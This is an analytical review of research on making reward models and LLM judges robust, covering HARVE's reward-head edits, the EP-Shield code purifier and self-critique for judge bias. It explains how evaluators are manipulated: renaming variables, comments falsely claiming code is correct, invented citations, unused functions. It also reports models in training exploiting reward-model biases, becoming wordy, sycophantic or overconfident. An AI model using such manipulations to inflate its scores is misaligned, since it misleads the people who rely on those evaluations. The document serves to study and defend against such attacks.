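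The improvement is real but small, and none of the comparisons measures reward hacking directly by counting exploits. Low drift could simply mean that the model learned less, but the judge's preference makes that less likely. So does the result for the most strongly hardened reward model, which produced a better chat model than the ordinary one despite being hardly more accurate (67.1% compared with 66.9%). This result also suggests that robustness helped beyond any gain in accuracy. A better test would count particular exploits over a long run, as Li and colleagues did for empty responses.

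### HARVE: editing the reward head

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning isn't needed. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one that looks just as good. For 784 of them, two attorneys prepared legal questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as an invented citation or a missing caveat, without changing its length much. The other 419 come from an existing benchmark. Eight reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but one of them preferred it in only 21% of the pairs where the flaw was missing caveats.

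HARVE changes only the reward head. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues choose the three or four types of legal flaw that it handles worst. They take the training pairs on which it prefers the flawed response and average the difference between the two internal vectors, $h_{\text{flawed}} - h_{\text{good}}$. The average gives a direction for each type of flaw. The edit then removes the part of the head that lies along these directions:

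$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the space that the directions span, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit.

If the difference between two responses lies entirely in that space, the edit multiplies the gap between their scores by $1 - \alpha$. If the flawed response leads by 2 points, the responses tie with $\alpha = 1$, and the flawed one trails by half a point with $\alpha = 1.25$. This probably explains why the chosen strength was above 1 for all eight models (1.1 to 2.5). The edited head penalises these features rather than just ignoring them, so it could also mark down a good answer that is rightly confident.

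The baseline was fine-tuning on 157 RewardHackBench pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. The following rates of preferring the good response are averages of the published results for the eight models. The fine-tuning column uses the mixture of five ordinary pairs to each RewardHackBench pair, which did slightly better than a three-to-one mixture.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
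| Flaws that HARVE targeted | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other flaws | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard set | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

HARVE gains 24 points on the targeted flaws, nearly 17 more than fine-tuning. The paper's text puts the gain at 21.1 points and the lead over fine-tuning at 13.7, which doesn't match its detailed results. It also reports that HARVE improved every model on the other flaws, but three of the eight got slightly worse. On average, fine-tuning did better than HARVE on those other flaws.

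### Whether the comparison is fair

The comparison is fair in one respect, since both methods had the same 157 examples of flawed responses. HARVE makes better use of a very small set, sometimes estimating a direction from only three pairs.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of HARVE with fine-tuning is not a fair test of adversarial fine-tuning as Adv-RM or Tamber and colleagues practise it. The fine-tuned baseline used a small LoRA adapter, one learning rate and fewer than 200 weight updates, and it froze the reward head, which is the part HARVE edits. Fine-tuning barely changed some models, raising the largest from 73.2% to 75.4% on the targeted flaws, which suggests too little training. No attacker searched for new failures after the first round. Liu and colleagues also tuned HARVE's strength separately for each model, partly by its performance on RM-Bench, which makes the RM-Bench result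 less independent.

HARVE also hasn't been used to provide rewards for training another model. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, partly fills both gaps. It prepares an edit for each of several features, such as length or confidence, and picks the ones that most affect scores on a new dataset. It beat the better of two fine-tuning baselines by 2.3 to 13.2 points on three benchmarks. Models trained with an edited reward model were less wordy and less sycophantic, with similar quality according to Claude Sonnet 5. But neither baseline had an attacker that learns.

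Editing the head has limits that more examples may not remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that removing directions works for biases about length, uncertainty and position, but that sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing style resist such simple corrections. The sycophancy result seems to conflict with BiasReducer's, and the difference may depend on the reward model or how researchers measure sycophancy.

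Another risk is that the model in training will exploit a different bias once one is corrected. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward for a small Llama model. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had not changed. They prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened. HARVE's results have the same limitation because they come from fixed pairs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring several features of the resulting responses, including ones the correction didn't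 target.

### What carries over to judges that write verdicts

Both kinds of judge need testing against stronger and unfamiliar attacks, and in real training runs. Lamparth and colleagues' proof covers any numerical reward, including a rubric score or a YES converted to 1.

The methods themselves depend more on numerical output. Adv-RM's attacker learns from small changes in the gap between two scores. If both judges answer only YES or NO, the attacker gets no signal until it finds a response on which they disagree. The penalty on altered copies has a similar problem, because an alteration can bring the judge close to changing its verdict without changing it.

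When a judge's first word is its verdict, though, the logit gap that Li and colleagues measured acts as a hidden score, much like the output of a reward head. Developers with access to the weights could in principle train on that gap or edit the direction behind it. This would extend the published experiments, and Liu and colleagues note that HARVE doesn't directly cover judges that compare responses by generating text.

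Judges that reason before deciding are harder to defend this way. Their verdict depends on the reasoning they have written, so correcting the final step may not help if an attack has already distorted that reasoning. If a commercial judge returns only text, an operator can't edit its head or compute its gradients, and must change the instructions or add defences outside the judge.

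## EP-Shield: training on pairs of adversarial and purified code

He and colleagues suggested training code judges on pairs of adversarial and purified programs, but ran no experiment. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, had already built a large collection of such pairs. They used it to train EP-Shield, a model that cleans up code before another model reads it, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether a judge should be trained on pairs.

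### Renaming variables to mislead a model

Identifiers are the names programmers give to variables and functions. Renaming a variable everywhere it occurs doesn't change what the program does. In an identifier substitution attack, the attacker changes these names until a model reading the code makes a mistake.

In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, the attack renames the variable `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and the method `copy` to `create`. "Blace" isn't a word, and `create` no longer fits the copying function that appears with it, so a programmer would probably find both names odd. GPT-4 gave the altered code 2 out of 5 for naturalness, a measure of how closely code follows normal programming habits.

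Mu and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of such attacks, because names chosen to confuse a model rarely suit the program. They tested four attacks and had GPT-4 score the output. MHM and WIR, which use largely random replacements, averaged 1.16 and 1.18. ALERT, which searches for names that fit the context, averaged 1.94, and Beam-Attack, which also accounts for the type of statement, averaged 2.33.

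These scores probably exaggerate how obvious the attacks are. GPT-4 saw the original program next to the altered one, and the prompt told it which was adversarial. Even so, when Beam-Attack targeted the PLBART model on code summarisation, 47% of the altered programs scored 3 or more.

### From 50,000 attacks to 46,000 pairs

Mu and colleagues attacked three small models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, on three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), finding security vulnerabilities, and summarising code in a sentence. They kept only the attacks that worked, which left more than 50,000 altered programs.

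GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of each altered program and scored its naturalness. In a separate step, Mu and colleagues prompted it to purify the programs by finding the names that an attacker had probably changed and replacing them with sensible ones, leaving everything else alone. They gave each purified program to the model that the attack had fooled, and discarded the program if the model still made the mistake. About 46,000 programs remained.

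One of the programs converts four bytes into a floating-point number. After an attack renamed the function from `float4` to `f256` and a parameter from `d` to `j`, the model's summary referred to "the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield renamed the function to `calculateFloat` and the parameters to `byte1` through `byte4`, and the summary became "Calculate a float from four bytes".

The filter checks whether the fooled model recovers, but not whether the program still behaves the same. That may be good enough for summaries. When a model judges correctness, however, a purifier that accidentally broke or repaired the program would change which verdict is right.

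### The two training objectives

Mu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for code, to do both of GPT-4's jobs. The training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathbb{E}\, \log P_\theta(e, s \mid I_e, c_o, c_a)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\, \log P_\theta(c_p \mid I_p, c_o, c_a)$$

where $c_o$ is the original code, $c_a$ the attacked code and $c_p$ the purified code. $I_e$ and $I_p$ are the instructions for the two jobs, $e$ is the written analysis and $s$ the naturalness score. The first objective makes GPT-4's analysis and score more probable, and the second does the same for its purified code.

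Both formulas include the original code, which a defender doesn't have. A model given both the original and the attacked code can find the changed names by comparing them, but in use it sees only the submission and has to recognise that a name is odd. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this and change the prompt for use. Their published purification prompt contains only the attacked code, so the second formula may not describe what they did.

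EP-Shield's scores agree fairly well with human ratings. Six programmers, each with at least three years' experience, rated the test programs. EP-Shield gave the same score 65% of the time and was within one point 95% of the time. The test programs came from the paired data, so the agreement may be weaker when the original is missing.

### Purification compared with adversarial fine-tuning

Mu and colleagues compared EP-Shield with two other defences, purification by GPT-4 and adversarial fine-tuning of the attacked model. The table shows the percentage of previously successful attacks that each defence stopped, over all four attack methods.

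| Task | Attacked model | Adversarial fine-tuning | GPT-4 as purifier | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 89.32% | 96.73% | 98.81% |
| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 20.82% | 97.58% | 98.22% |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 89.77% | 99.02% | 98.64% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 92.22% | 98.23% | 95.93% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeGPT | 88.45% | 95.78% | 93.39% |
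| Vulnerability detection | PLBART | 87.51% | 86.06% | 87.24% |
| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 74.74% | 92.02% | 91.08% |
| Summarisation | CodeGPT | 65.86% | 89.76% | 89.00% |
| Summarisation | PLBART | 80.22% | 91.01% | 89.70% |

EP-Shield did better than adversarial fine-tuning in eight of the nine settings. It did about as well as GPT-4 and cost much less. An attacker may need more than 2,000 queries to find one successful renaming, and Mu and colleagues estimate that purifying all those queries with GPT-4 would cost about $18.

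Mu and colleagues see the 20.82% for CodeGPT as a sign that adversarial fine-tuning is unstable. A failed training run seems at least as likely, since the same method stopped 88% of attacks on CodeGPT in vulnerability detection. The paper's headline improvement of more than 83 percentage points comes from one attack in this setting. Across the other eight settings, EP-Shield's average lead is about 9 points, which is still substantial.

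The same Qwen model also provided much of the benefit without training on attacks. In clone detection, it stopped between 64% and 81% of attacks before fine-tuning, depending on the attack and the attacked model, and between 95% and 99.5% afterwards.

### Test examples that GPT-4 had already purified

The test set makes purification look better than it is. Mu and colleagues trained the purifier on half of the 46,000 pairs and tested it on the other half, but they had already removed every program that GPT-4 failed to purify, so the test set lacked the hardest cases for a purifier. Nothing suggests that these cases would also be the hardest for adversarial fine-tuning, so the filter probably favours EP-Shield in the comparison.

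The effect can't be very large if the filter explains most of the gap between 50,000 and 46,000. If EP-Shield had failed on all of the missing 8%, its average success rate would fall from about 94% to 86%. Oddly, GPT-4 scores below 100% on programs it had supposedly purified successfully. Its output can vary between runs, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The two halves may also overlap. Four attacks on three models can produce many altered versions of one program, and Mu and colleagues don't mention keeping all of them in the same half. If versions of the same program were in both halves, EP-Shield may have learned suitable names for some test programs during training.

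### An unseen attack, an unseen task and false alarms

The tests on new material are more informative. The training data included no examples from RNNS, a renaming attack. In vulnerability detection, EP-Shield stopped 99.5% of RNNS attacks on CodeBERT, 97.3% on CodeGPT and 87.3% on PLBART, compared with 73.0%, 66.0% and 82.4% for adversarial fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the purifier can handle names chosen by a different method, but the test covers only renaming.

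EP-Shield did less well on an unseen task, identifying who wrote a program. It stopped between 69% and 77% of attacks, depending on the method, while adversarial fine-tuning stopped between 58% and 65%. The task may explain the lower rates. A programmer's choice of names is part of their style, and replacing odd names with conventional ones can remove the evidence the model needs.

EP-Shield can also flag code as attacked when its naturalness score is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it wrongly flagged 3.9% to 9.5% of clean programs, depending on the dataset. With a threshold of 3, it wrongly flagged 7.3% to 16.8%. A threshold of 1 reduced false alarms to at most 2.4% but would miss many ALERT and Beam-Attack programs, which often score 2.

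When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is modest. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contain an attack and the detector wrongly flags 6% of the rest, it raises about 59 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. Rejecting every flagged program would mostly punish honest authors with unusual naming habits. Purifying them instead might do less harm, but Mu and colleagues didn't test what the purifier does to clean code.

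### Why EP-Shield is an external defence

The LLM-as-a-Judge in the title of Mu and colleagues' paper rates the naturalness of names. EP-Shield protects small models that classify or summarise code. It only cleans their input, so it is an external defence.

*Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an earlier defence that detects and removes outlier variable names and balances robustness and accuracy well. Another defence was completely immune to renaming by design but made the model less accurate. EP-Shield goes further by replacing a suspicious name with one that suits the program.

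Adversarial fine-tuning, the baseline, is the part of the experiment closest to intrinsic hardening, and it performed worse than EP-Shield. This counts against He and colleagues' view that hardening the model is the more powerful approach. But it is weak evidence about LLM judges, which are far larger than CodeBERT and read a description of the task along with the code. Mu and colleagues did not test whether a judge trained on their pairs could assess program correctness.

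### What harmless edits do to judges of code

LLM judges have the weakness that such training is meant to fix. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected a correct and an incorrect human-written solution to each of 200 programming problems in each of five languages. They then edited the solutions without changing what the code does, for example by replacing variable names with 24 random letters or adding a comment. The table shows some of the Python results. The acceptance rates for wrong programs include the judges' ordinary mistakes, so they are not FPRs.

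| Judge | Wrong programs accepted: no edit | Random names | Comment claiming the code is correct | Correct programs accepted: no edit | Comment misdescribing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 44.6% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 31.0% | 34.7% | 64.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 18.1% | 41.9% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

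Meaningless names usually made the judges more lenient. In a closer look at Gemini, one-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, but random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names had a larger effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge may treat long names as a sign of sophistication.

A purifier like EP-Shield would probably catch names made of 24 random letters. Its instructions allow it to change only identifiers, so it would leave comments untouched, and comments had larger effects than renaming for most of these judges. It would also leave unused functions in place. Adding eight of these raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%.

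The judges in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and renaming may matter less for newer models. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested whether models can predict a program's output. GPT-5.2 was right 86% of the time on the original programs and 87% after renaming, but only 23% after an edit that writes out a loop's repeated steps. This suggests that training pairs should include changes to a program's structure as well as its names, although predicting output is a different task from judging.

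An older review, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), gives another reason to vary the changes used in training. It describes a study in which the robustness of adversarially trained code models depended strongly on the types of change used. Examples that fooled the model also helped more than arbitrary changes, which supports Mu and colleagues' decision to keep only successful attacks.

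### Reward models trained to ignore rewording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, come closer to testing the roadmap's idea. They trained a scoring reward model on pairs of responses with the same meaning, then tested it on altered code, among other things. Their loss for each example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the human score for response $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of it. The second term resembles Tamber and colleagues' penalty on altered copies, but it applies whichever version scores higher. With $\alpha = 10$, the value they used, scores of 3.0 and 2.5 for the two versions add 2.5 to the loss.

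The edits to Python code included shortening variable names, adding comments that described good code as bad, and appending a wrong solution where it would never run. Wu and colleagues report combined results for code and arithmetic. Across all the edits to these questions, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.9%, while the accuracy of the model trained on paraphrases fell from 84.9% to 69.1%. Training on paraphrases therefore raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on altered questions but lowered it by 1.7 points on unaltered ones.

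The gain is small, but the training data were open-ended conversations with no dedicated code examples, so training on pairs of programs might well help more. However, the edits were fixed in advance, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks tailored to a particular model to do more damage. Consistent with this, Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training barely reduced the success of attacks that searched for the most effective edits.

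### Planted bugs teach the opposite lesson

A more common way to train on paired code is to plant a bug in a working program. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to point out errors in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it during a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. It updated that critic twice while collecting the data, so the contractors had to keep inventing harder bugs.

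The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT was trained against it. Knowing where the bug was helped contractors tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded convincing. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even at finding bugs that had arisen naturally. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because people agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

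CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues note that planted bugs are more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) found that the source of the bugs can affect training. They had coding agents add features to existing software and collected the bugs that the agents introduced by accident. Models trained to repair 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other collections.

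Training on a planted bug should teach a judge to change its verdict from accept to reject even if the text hardly changes, whereas training on a harmless renaming should teach it to keep its verdict. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (2024) tested code models on both kinds of change and found them better at ignoring harmless edits than at noticing edits that change the code's behaviour.

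Each kind of pair has a drawback when used alone. A judge trained only on renamed pairs could stay consistent by giving every program the same verdict. Training only on planted bugs doesn't teach a judge which differences to ignore, and it might lead the judge to treat any unusual detail as a sign of a bug.

The same issue arises in *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which trained code reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, some with planted bugs. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, picked the functionally correct program in 94.3% of test pairs, compared with 88.8% for the best older model tested. The paper also reports that the benefits extend to adversarial tests. But every training pair has a better and a worse program, and the loss rewards a wider gap between their scores. It lacks an equivalent of the second term in Wu and colleagues' loss, which covers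 two programs that deserve the same score.

### An experiment that would test the idea

Testing the roadmap's proposal would require both kinds of pair. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how to plant the bugs automatically. Its method changes one operator, number or condition in each copy of a correct solution to a short Python problem, and keeps only the copies that fail a hidden test. This produced 7,358 bugs in 726 problems. Half of the training prompts contain correct programs, so the model can't succeed by calling every program buggy.

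Renaming the variables in both the correct and the buggy programs would then give four versions of each:

| Version | Passes the tests | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Accept |
| Original, renamed | Yes | Accept |
| Planted bug | No | Reject |
| Planted bug, renamed | No | Reject |

Half of the renamed programs in this set are correct, so the judge can't use names to predict the right verdict. The labels come from running the code, unlike SafeReview's training targets, which depended on the judge's own opinion.

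Developers could train one judge on all four versions and another on the same number of examples without renaming. Comparing the two would show what the renamed programs add to ordinary judge training, which accounted for most of Master-RM's robustness. They could also put a purifier in front of the second judge to compare hardening directly with an external defence.

Tests of all three would need to use new programs, measure both FPR and TPR, and include edits missing from the training data, such as misleading comments and rewritten loops. They should also include an attacker who searches for new names that fool each system. If the first judge did as well as the third, developers would have a reason to drop the purifier. If it resisted only renaming, they would still need a defence against other edits that don't change what the program does.

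## Asking a judge to critique its own verdict for bias

Operators who can't fine-tune a commercial judge can still change its instructions. The roadmap by He and colleagues proposed that a judge criticise its own verdict and revise it, but did not test the idea. Yin, Wu and colleagues at the bank Capital One tested it in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026).

The experiment is about bias, a judge's systematic preference for something irrelevant, such as length or a confident tone. Removing a bias also removes a way to manipulate the judge.

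### A warning before the verdict and a critique after it

Bias-aware prompting adds a warning to the judge's instructions. For authority bias, for example, the warning is that citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that an answer may be right even if it sounds casual or unsure. The judge then gives its verdict as usual, in a single call.

Self-debiasing takes three calls to the same model:

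1. The judge gives a verdict under ordinary instructions, which name no particular bias and forbid any explanation.
2. The model acts as a critic. It receives the question, the answers, the verdict and a definition of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether that bias influenced the verdict, and ends with YES or NO.
3. The judge receives the question and answers again, along with its first verdict and the critique, and makes a final decision. The prompt tells it to use its own judgement and treat the critique as a reference.

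After the judge decides which answer is correct, the critic has to decide why the judge chose that answer. The judge gives no reasons, so the critic must infer them from the choice alone. The critic is also instructed to output NO in ambiguous cases.

### Results on seven biases

Yin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used 500 items for each of seven biases. Four of the test sets came from earlier work and measure preferences for the first answer shown, for longer answers (verbosity), for the answer a supposed majority prefers (bandwagon) and for a cheerful tone (sentiment).

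The team built the other three sets, on authority, confidence and formatting. They used Llama 3.3 70B to add invented citations, emphatic certainty or a textbook layout to wrong answers, and to make the correct answers casual, hesitant or plain. One question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites a 2021 paper reporting that phones die.

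The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer. For position bias, it shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The last column shows the results when a separate model, RBD-8B, writes the critique.

| Judge | Bias | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique | RBD-8B's critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Verbosity | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
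| Claude Opus 4.6 | Position | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Verbosity | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Position | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
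| Gemma 4 26B | Verbosity | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Position | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

Yin and colleagues report that self-critique improved scores for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, which matches their detailed results. The exception was position bias on gpt-oss-120b. Scores rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the largest gain was 15.2 points, for Gemma on verbosity bias. Some gains are too small to mean much. Claude's score on confidence bias rose by 0.4 points, which is two answers out of 500, while its position bias score ranged from 91.2% to 92.6% across three nearly identical set-ups.

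The warning was less reliable. It raised 13 scores, lowered seven and left one unchanged, so the paper somewhat overstates the result when it calls the improvements consistent. Two-thirds of the warning's total gain came from the scores for authority bias.

The tests can't show whether either method overcorrects, because in every test except the one for position bias, the correct answer is always the one without the tempting feature. A judge could score 100% on authority bias by always rejecting the answer with citations, much as a yes/no judge can reach an FPR of zero by always outputting NO. The warning describes this pattern, with its instructions to distrust citations and not to penalise casual answers. A fairer test would include items where the answer with citations is right.

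The scores also include mistakes unrelated to bias. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same answers before rewriting, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were due to bias.

### Why the critic missed authority bias

On authority bias, the warning raised Claude's accuracy by 11.8 points, while self-critique raised it by only 5.6. The warning fixed 62 of the 106 items Claude got wrong under the ordinary prompt, and self-critique fixed 28.

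In a typical failure, the critic correctly identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased. One question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* confirmed. The wrong answer is that the paper documented a link with vaccination, and the correct answer hesitantly denies any link. The critic wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it output NO on the grounds that the judge had probably chosen the wrong answer for addressing the question more directly.

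The critic's instructions made this outcome likely, because any plausible innocent motive makes a case ambiguous. Asking the critic whether the verdict was correct might have caught the error, but Yin and colleagues did not try that.

Letting the judge explain its verdict might not give the critic much more evidence of bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and checked whether judges mentioned them. Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points, although it never mentioned a date in its written reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates 57% of the time, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

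Showing the judge its first verdict may also make it less likely to change it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 222 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content, all of which an earlier model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% correctly when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the earlier model's wrong label. The prompt with the label also described the case as a revision, so the label may not account for the whole drop.

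A warning to disregard earlier results had mixed effects. On 219 other cases, a wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% without the warning and caused no drop with it. On a separate task with numerical scores, the warning did not reduce the effect of an earlier low score. Self-debiasing could avoid some of this risk if the final prompt included the critic's comments on the answers but left out the first verdict.

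### Hiding the judge's identity or the name of the bias

A critic might approve a verdict because it recognises the verdict as its own. To check this, Yin and colleagues told Claude that the same verdicts were either its own or another model's. The final scores differed by at most 0.8 points on any bias.

At first sight, this conflicts with Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), who found in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that models flag an error far more often when it seems to come from outside their own reasoning. They put the same wrong claim either in the model's earlier reasoning or in a separate message, such as one from the user or a memory store. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when the claim also appeared as a memory.

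The two results are probably compatible. Yin and colleagues' critic always received the verdict in a new prompt, so the verdict was outside the model's own reasoning and only its description changed. This may be one advantage of a separate critique over asking a judge to reconsider partway through its reasoning. However, Chen and colleagues measured whether models named the error, and the models often reached the right final answer without naming it.

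Because an operator may not know which bias to name, Yin and colleagues tried one critic that looked for any systematic bias and another that received definitions of all seven biases but not which one applied. Averaged over the seven tests, Claude scored 91.2% with no critique, 93.0% with the general critic, 93.3% with all the definitions and 94.4% with the right bias named. The general critic achieved only a little over half the gain from naming the right bias, although Yin and colleagues call it nearly as effective. On verbosity, the general critic added 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when the prompt named the bias.

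### RBD-8B, a critic trained to find bias

Self-debiasing follows the structure of the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD), which Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. RBD is an external defence because it is a separate model that critiques the judge's verdict. If RBD detects bias, the judge reconsiders its verdict using the critique. This repeats until RBD detects no bias or the cycle reaches a set limit.

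To create training data, the team edited items to tempt a judge into a mistake. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original item and wrong on the edited one. A stronger reasoning model then explained each case, and the team trained RBD on about 1,670 explanations that reached the correct label.

The 8-billion-parameter version, RBD-8B, raised the accuracy of eight judges from 2024 by an average of 18.5 points on verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias. Its written explanation helped more than its yes/no label. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on verbosity bias rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when RBD-8B supplied only the label, and to 91.2% when it supplied the full explanation.

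Yang and colleagues argue that judges cannot produce such reasoning through self-reflection alone, but their evidence for this is weak because they did not ask a judge to write its own critique. They instead compared RBD-8B with a prompt that told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid particular biases, and the prompt barely helped. When Yin and colleagues tested self-critique against RBD-8B, the judge's own critique did better in all but one of the 21 combinations. However, the critics differed greatly in size. With Claude as the judge, the comparison was between an 8-billion-parameter model and one of the strongest models available at the time.

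Yin and colleagues report that RBD-8B did worst on the biases its training hadn't covered. On authority, confidence and formatting, it lowered the score in five of nine cases, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. It raised the score in three, all on authority, and left one unchanged. They caution that the comparison tests only how an existing detector handles unfamiliar biases, and that training it on them would probably improve its results.

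Unfamiliarity can't be the whole problem, because RBD-8B's largest failures were on position bias, which its training covered. Consistency fell for all three judges, including by 23 points for Gemma. RBD-8B may have learned the error patterns of older judges and so flag too many sound verdicts from newer ones. Yin and colleagues don't report RBD-8B's false alarm rate, which would help to settle this.

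### A reflection instruction without a second pass

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a form of self-critique that needs only one call. They added a general instruction to the system prompt telling the judge to check its reasoning for bias and adjust if necessary, and compared this with a warning about four specific biases. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output.

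The planted cue was a sentence claiming that an expert or a majority supported a wrong answer. Chemistry contains factual multiple-choice questions, and Truthy-DPO contains pairs of responses, one of which is preferred. The figures are accuracies averaged over the five models.

| Planted cue | Dataset | No cue | Cue | Cue with reflection | Cue with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Chemistry | 55% | 39% | 55% | 53% |
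| Expert | Truthy-DPO | 65% | 64% | 65% | 66% |
| Majority | Chemistry | 50% | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| Majority | Truthy-DPO | 64% | 47% | 57% | 66% |

Reflection undid the damage from false experts on Chemistry. On Truthy-DPO, where false experts had done almost no damage on average, reflection raised accuracy by 13 points for Llama but lowered it by 6 for GPT-4o and 5 for DeepSeek-V3. The warning worked better than reflection against false majorities on Truthy-DPO, but slightly lowered accuracy on Chemistry. Against position bias, reflection changed the averages by between −1 and +4 points.

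In the third row, the false majority had not lowered average accuracy on Chemistry, yet the reflection instruction raised it by 8 points. The instruction probably made the models answer more carefully in general, so part of its benefit elsewhere may have had little to do with bias. The same could be true of self-debiasing, where the critic reasons step by step but the judge had to answer without explanation.

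Across the four rows of the table, reflection added about 9 points on average for the two reasoning models and 8 for the other three, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is particularly effective for reasoning models.

### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an older reason to doubt that self-critique can work. Models answered questions, reviewed their answers and answered again, without outside information. Accuracy almost always fell. On school word problems, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

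Earlier studies reported gains, but some used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, which is the main danger of revision. Huang and colleagues argue that models fail to correct themselves because they cannot reliably tell whether their own reasoning is correct. If a judge can't tell which answer is right the first time, asking it to look again gives it no new information.

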